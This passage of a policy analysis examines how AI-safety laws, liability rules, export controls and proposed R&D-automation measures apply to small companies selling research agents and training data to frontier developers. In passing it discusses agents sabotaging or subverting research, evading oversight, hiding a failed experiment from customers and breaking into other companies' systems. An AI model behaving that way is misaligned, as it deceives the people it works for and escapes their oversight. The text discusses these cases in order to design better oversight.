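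Anthropic does not let an organisation act as the reviewer if its revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This would probably exclude a data vendor that also sells evaluations.

### What the laws require

The table applies five laws and bills to the two companies. Some of the triggers measure training compute by the total number of calculations.

| Rule | Trigger | 40-person seller | Frontier developer that buys from it |
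|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the EU market; stricter duties generally above 10²⁵ calculations | No duties, unless it heavily modifies a model | Documents the model and its data, assesses serious risks and reports incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; fuller duties above $500m in revenue | No duties | Publishes a safety framework, reports incidents and assesses risks from internal use |
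| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier training and more than $500m in revenue | No duties | Publishes a safety framework and reports incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than $500m in revenue | No duties | Undergoes audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | A developer's choice to seek certification | Could apply | Could apply |

Whether a company meets these triggers depends more on its money than on its number of staff. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations costs about $14m, and one of 10²⁶ about $140m. The hypothetical seller could not afford the larger run, but Discovery Loop could, because it has $1.2bn in seed funding despite having only 43 employees.

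If Discovery Loop trained such a model, SB 53 would require it to publish information about the model on release and to report critical safety incidents. The company would not have to publish a full safety framework until its revenue passed $500m. Investors' money does not count as revenue, so a research start-up could run large-scale experiments for years before the fuller duties applied.

SB 53 also leaves a gap around bought agents. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of "its frontier models", as quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. If the seller's agents run on a rival developer's model, it is doubtful whether the customer has to include them. The rival has to assess its own internal use, but not its customers' use. Both companies could therefore follow the law without either of them assessing the agents that are doing the research.

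The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. If an agent broke into another company's computers and copied some files, the incident might not fall into any of them. SB 53 also does not let California halt a training run, though the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation.

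The EU law goes further by letting the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and by requiring developers to record where their training data came from and how they selected it. Datasets that a developer buys should therefore appear in the file it keeps for regulators. The law also requires some disclosure of training compute, which many frontier developers stopped publishing in 2024.

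A seller could come under the EU rules by modifying a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said a company generally becomes responsible for a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a third would cost about $4.6m at the prices above. Most sellers that adapt an open-weight model would spend far less.

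The EU law also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A university's research agent would probably qualify. A product that improves a bank's fraud model is harder to call purely scientific, so its seller would be taking a risk by relying on the exemption.

Unlike the other American measures, SB 813 as introduced would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given a developer a defence in some injury lawsuits. A small seller that could pay for the assessment might also want a certificate to reassure customers.

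### Measures that would show how much research AI does

The measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* could fill some of the gaps the laws leave. They cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still supervise the work. The table's sensitivity column gives the paper's ratings for developers, and the last column shows how each measure applies to the hypothetical seller.

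| Measure | What it would reveal | Sensitivity for developers | What the seller could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Low | Its agents' scores |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add value | Low to moderate | Results on public tasks |
| Planted sabotage | How often oversight catches it | Low to moderate | The detection rate, without the methods |
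| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision the AI needs | Low to moderate | Its agents' scores |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Low to moderate | Results on public tests |
| Staff surveys | Where AI saves time | Low | Averages |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still set the direction | High | A summary of its own decisions |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether they now mostly supervise AI | Low to moderate | Broad categories |
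| Faults in AI's work | Whether review catches mistakes | Moderate to high | Totals for all customers |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How often AI works against its supervisors | Moderate to high | Totals for all customers |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the research | Moderate to high | Headcount |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to running agents | High | A rough share |
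| Compute's share of R&D spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to chips | Moderate | The percentage |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom it has | Moderate to high | Its default settings |

The seller could start by publishing test scores and default permissions, which describe its own product and reveal nothing about customers. Totals for all customers are safe to publish only if the seller has enough customers. Suppose a seller with two customers publishes that its agents made 30 serious mistakes in a year. A customer that saw 10 of them can work out that the other saw 20. A government body could avoid this by collecting figures from many sellers in confidence and publishing only the industry total. The paper recommends confidential reporting for several of the more sensitive measures.

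Measures of R&D automation that cover only AI developers can miss research the developers buy. Suppose a developer spends $60m on compute and $40m on researchers, so compute makes up 60% of its R&D spending. If it replaces $10m worth of researchers with its own agents, which use $10m of compute, the share rises to 70%, a sign of automation. If it instead pays an outside seller $10m for the same research, the payment counts under other costs and the share stays at 60%. The seller's agents run on the seller's chips, so they don't show up in the developer's figures on internal compute use either.

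The seller could fix this by telling the customer what share of the fee paid for compute. If it were 80%, the customer could add $8m to its compute spending and report a share of 68%. Trammell has proposed a broader measure of how far a process could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This would count the people at the seller and at the chip factory, but it would be much harder to calculate.

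The measures of faults and reviews are meant to track the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. Suppose agents write 1,000 code changes a year and 50 contain a fault. Staff review every change and catch 40 of the faults, so ten get through. The next year the agents write 5,000 changes with the same fault rate, but staff still have time to review only 1,000. Ten faults get through review again, and the 4,000 unreviewed changes contain another 200, so the total is 21 times what it was the year before.

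A developer that tracked only the fault rate or only how well reviewers did would miss this, so the paper recommends combining measures. For example, it would be a bad sign if AI took a larger part in major decisions while faults in its work became more common.

Even a full set of measures would have weaknesses. Most measures record automation that has already happened. If the last task done by people held up all the others, automating it might barely change the figures but speed up progress enormously. A company could also understate its automation to avoid regulation, so outsiders would need to check the most important figures. Fault counts are open to dispute because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a fault in a scientific analysis.

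### Leaks through shared vendors

A developer's orders reveal what it is working on, and the pass rates show how well its current model performs. The breach at Mercor showed that one vendor's security failure can put several developers' information at risk.

Spreading orders across vendors makes a breach more likely but limits how much each breach exposes. If one vendor holds all of a developer's orders, a 3% annual chance of a breach is a 3% chance that all of them are exposed. With ten equally secure vendors that each hold a tenth of the orders, the annual chance of at least one breach rises to 26%, but each breach exposes only a tenth. The expected loss is the same in both cases. It would be higher with ten vendors if the small ones had weaker security, which is likely.

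Developers can limit what a vendor learns by leaving out the purpose of an order, asking for old tasks to be deleted and having contractors work on the developer's own platform. Research agents need more access than task writers do, because they have to read code and see results. Security rules may restrict that access. OpenAI, for example, considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A seller whose agents normally run on its own servers would presumably have to install them inside OpenAI's isolated cluster, which would also make it harder for the agents to send anything out.

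### Who pays when an agent causes harm

In 2026, AI models got into other companies' systems because of misconfigured tests run by an outside contractor. When an agent does something like this, the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that gave it access may share the blame. An AI agent is not a legal person, so an injured party has to sue one or more of these companies.

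The contract largely decides whether the seller or the customer pays for a loss. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the customer pays the 40-person seller $300,000 a year and an agent's error ruins a training run that cost $10m. Under that cap, the customer could recover 3% of its loss. A higher cap would let the customer claim more, but a seller with revenue of $20m could not pay many $10m claims without insurance.

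A company whose systems the agent broke into never signed that contract, so the cap does not bind it. The company could try to show that the seller built the agent carelessly or that the customer gave the agent too much access. Many of these disputes would depend on records. A contract should therefore state which actions the agent may take without approval, who can change those settings, who keeps the logs and who can shut the agent down. A list of permissions, one of the 14 measures, would work for both reporting and contracts.

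The EU's revised product liability law makes it easier for individuals to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless. The law compensates only individuals, so a developer whose training run is ruined still has to rely on its contract.

### Customers in other countries

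Some rules on foreign sales apply to sellers of any size. American companies need a licence to send software or technical data covered by export controls to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes some Chinese AI developers. Published material is generally exempt, so a public set of training tasks is easier to share than a private one. A separate rule restricts the sale of large sets of sensitive personal data, such as medical records, to buyers linked to China.

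Export rules are harder to apply to services than to goods. If the seller sends its agent software to a foreign developer, it has exported a product. If the agent stays on American servers and returns only advice or test results, whether the rules apply depends more on what was sent and what the customer will do with it. The Commerce Department warned in 2025 that helping to train a model may require a licence if the provider knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. A seller can seldom be sure of a model's purpose from an order for coding tasks.

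None of the state laws in the table stops a seller from helping a foreign developer catch up, but the company that supplies the underlying model may impose stricter limits. Anthropic, for example, bars companies under Chinese control from using Claude, wherever they are based. A seller whose agents run on Claude would have to refuse those customers or switch models.

### Proposals to control the pace

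Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* made more specific proposals than "Pacing the Frontier", the July open letter that called for a way to slow down. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI promised to match it.

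Embedded evaluators could examine bought research if their access covered contractors and suppliers as well as staff. They could ask how much of a new training method came from an outside agent and check the answer against the developer's records. They would have no right to visit the seller unless the seller's contract allowed it. An agreement among developers alone would leave a larger gap. If each developer agreed to spend no more than $100m a month on running research agents, one at the limit could still pay a seller to run another $20m worth on the seller's chips, unless the agreement counted bought work.

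The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that sell data or research agents did not sign. An auditor could still examine a signatory's suppliers when reviewing that company's internal controls, much as financial auditors examine important contracts.

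OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours combining stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns when needed, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He expects that companies' frameworks may eventually have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors or governments checking compliance. OpenAI also said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A general mandatory standard could cover Recursive and Discovery Loop, which aim to automate their own research, even if they never sell to a frontier developer.

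On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, starting with proof that they could monitor their models' behaviour. The RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* says that OpenAI is considering several tests of progress, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

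The 40-person seller has no model of its own to measure, so the thresholds would not apply to it. Perplexity may also fail to reflect much of what sellers contribute, because reinforcement learning on purchased tasks can make a model better at spreadsheets or research without making it better at predicting text. Unless the other tests captured that improvement, a developer could buy a great deal of capability without approaching the threshold.

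### Whether to regulate sellers directly

The main argument for regulating sellers directly is that a seller knows how its agents behave across all its customers, while each customer sees only its own projects. If an agent hid a failed experiment from each of three customers, each might treat it as a one-off mistake. A seller that had to report serious incidents could warn its other customers. A rule for one popular seller would also reach many developers, including some too small for current laws to cover.

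Revenue thresholds also fit this market badly, because any of the four research companies described earlier could become important to AI progress well before earning $500m a year.

Cost is the most practical objection. A $500,000 audit would take 2.5% of the hypothetical seller's revenue, but only 0.0025% of the revenue of a developer that makes $20bn. Two people working full time on compliance would be 5% of the seller's staff. Investors could cover these costs for a company like Discovery Loop, but many environment start-ups might sell themselves to a larger company or leave the market. Even Anthropic, which wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work.

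Legislators would also struggle to define a seller of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* counts writing and debugging code, running experiments and analysing results as AI research when they help to develop an AI system. A law based on that definition would cover companies that sell general coding agents, and perhaps a law firm that wrote a few training tasks. If the law covered only products advertised as AI research, sellers could easily avoid it by changing their advertisements.

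Strict rules might also lead developers to do more of the work themselves. That would hurt the sellers, but the effect on safety is less clear. Work that moved from an unregulated start-up to a large developer would come under the developer's framework and laws such as SB 53. But fewer outsiders would know what the developer was doing, and control over AI research would become more concentrated.

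Putting most of the duties on the buyer would avoid many of these problems. Rules could require large developers to count the AI research they buy towards their thresholds, include it in their reports, and assess agents that run on other companies' models. The developers would then use their contracts to request the necessary information from sellers. The 40-person company would have to keep logs, report serious incidents to its customer and disclose how much of its fee it spent on compute, but it would not need its own safety framework or audit.

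Buyer-based duties would not cover a company that used its agents only to improve its own systems. Legislators could cover such companies with a threshold based on spending on research compute, rather than on revenue or the training of one very large model. A threshold of $50m a year, for example, would exempt the hypothetical seller. It would cover Recursive if the company spent the $410m in its Amazon contract evenly over eight years or less. Legislators would have to adjust the threshold in line with the price of computing, since the same money buys more experiments as chips improve.
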